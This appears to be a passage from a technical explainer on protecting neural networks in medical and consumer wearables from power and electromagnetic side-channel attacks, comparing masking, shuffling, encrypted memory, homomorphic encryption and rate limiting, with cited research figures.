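Neither hides the power draw of the computation, because the processor still has to decrypt the numbers before multiplying them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Yoshida and colleagues in a scenario where the weights may be encrypted in external memory. The researchers measured the accelerator's electromagnetic emissions while it worked with the decrypted weights, and recovered 19 of 20. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* lists Intel's SGX enclaves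 among the platforms that researchers have attacked through power. Attackers can also target the decryption circuit, since it uses a secret key repeatedly.

Isolation adds much less overhead than masking. *Towards Secure Machine Learning Acceleration* (Lee, 2024) presents a neural-network accelerator for small devices that treats its external memory as untrusted. The protection slows the accelerator by less than 4%, takes up 8.1% of its area and adds 16.5% to the energy per multiply-accumulate, compared with the 5.5-fold increase for masking on the MIT chip. Manufacturers should guard against changes to the memory's contents as well as theft, because Lee found that flipping less than 0.00005% of the bits was enough to do serious damage in networks that store only their nonzero weights.

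### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the watch encrypts the signal and sends it to a server, which runs the network without decrypting it. The server returns an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read.

In Paillier's scheme, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the power of 2 gives an encryption of twice the number. The example neuron has weights −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −4. The server raises the encrypted samples 3, 12 and 5 to the powers −1, 2 and −1, then multiplies the three results and an encryption of −4 together. This gives an encryption of 12, the neuron's usual output. ReLU is harder because the server can't check whether an encrypted number is negative, so designers often replace it with a polynomial.

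An attacker who measures the server's power sees only the effects of encrypted numbers. The weights also stay on the server, so nobody can extract them from a watch. But the watch still senses, digitizes and filters the signal unencrypted. It then encrypts every sample, which gives the attacker a new computation to measure. To display the diagnosis, the watch also has to decrypt it.

Current figures for ECGs come from a different use, in which several hospitals train a shared network. Help Net Security reports on a dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel, who simulated this with about 21,800 ECG recordings. Encryption added about 30% to the computation when each hospital had different patients but the same kinds of measurements. The overhead rose to about 450% when the hospitals held different information about the same patients, and to 1,200% in the most complicated arrangement. Accuracy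 stayed between about 97% and 99.9%.

The 30% figure has little bearing on a watch, because in that arrangement each hospital trains on its own readable records and encrypts only the updates it shares. This takes far less computation than running a whole network on encrypted samples. Yüksel's design uses a lighter form of encryption at the sensor and homomorphic encryption only for the computation that institutions share.

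### Choosing for two devices

If every unit of a consumer watch runs the same model, a competitor can extract the weights from a watch it owns, so shuffling and noise would only delay the theft. If the unprotected attack needs 100 traces, a 1,600-fold increase brings that to 160,000, which can be collected in less than three minutes at 1,000 traces a second. The wearer's signal is harder to steal, and the phone is usually an easier target.

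For such a watch, constant-time code, encrypted memory and a good supply filter are a sensible minimum. If the company is designing a new chip anyway, it could add hardware shuffling with a new order for every neuron. Masking makes sense mainly if the company thinks its weights are valuable enough to justify the design work.

Masking is easier to justify for a medical wearable with a patient-specific model, because the weights may reveal something about the patient and anyone who finds or steals the device can run the network on as many inputs as they like. An attacker can overcome noise and shuffling by recording for longer, but first-order masking also forces them to combine leakage from the shares. The manufacturer should split the samples into shares as soon as the analog-to-digital converter produces them and use fresh shares for each multiplication. Shuffling is still worth adding,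 because the extra noise hinders an attack more when it has to combine shares.

The device could also limit how often the neural network runs. At one inference every two hours, collecting 160,000 traces would take more than 36 years. An enclave or hardware would have to enforce the limit so that a thief couldn't switch it off. If the device also sends recordings to a hospital, homomorphic encryption could protect them on the hospital's server. The neural network on the device would still need protection, because a warning about a dangerous heart rhythm shouldn't depend on a radio connection.
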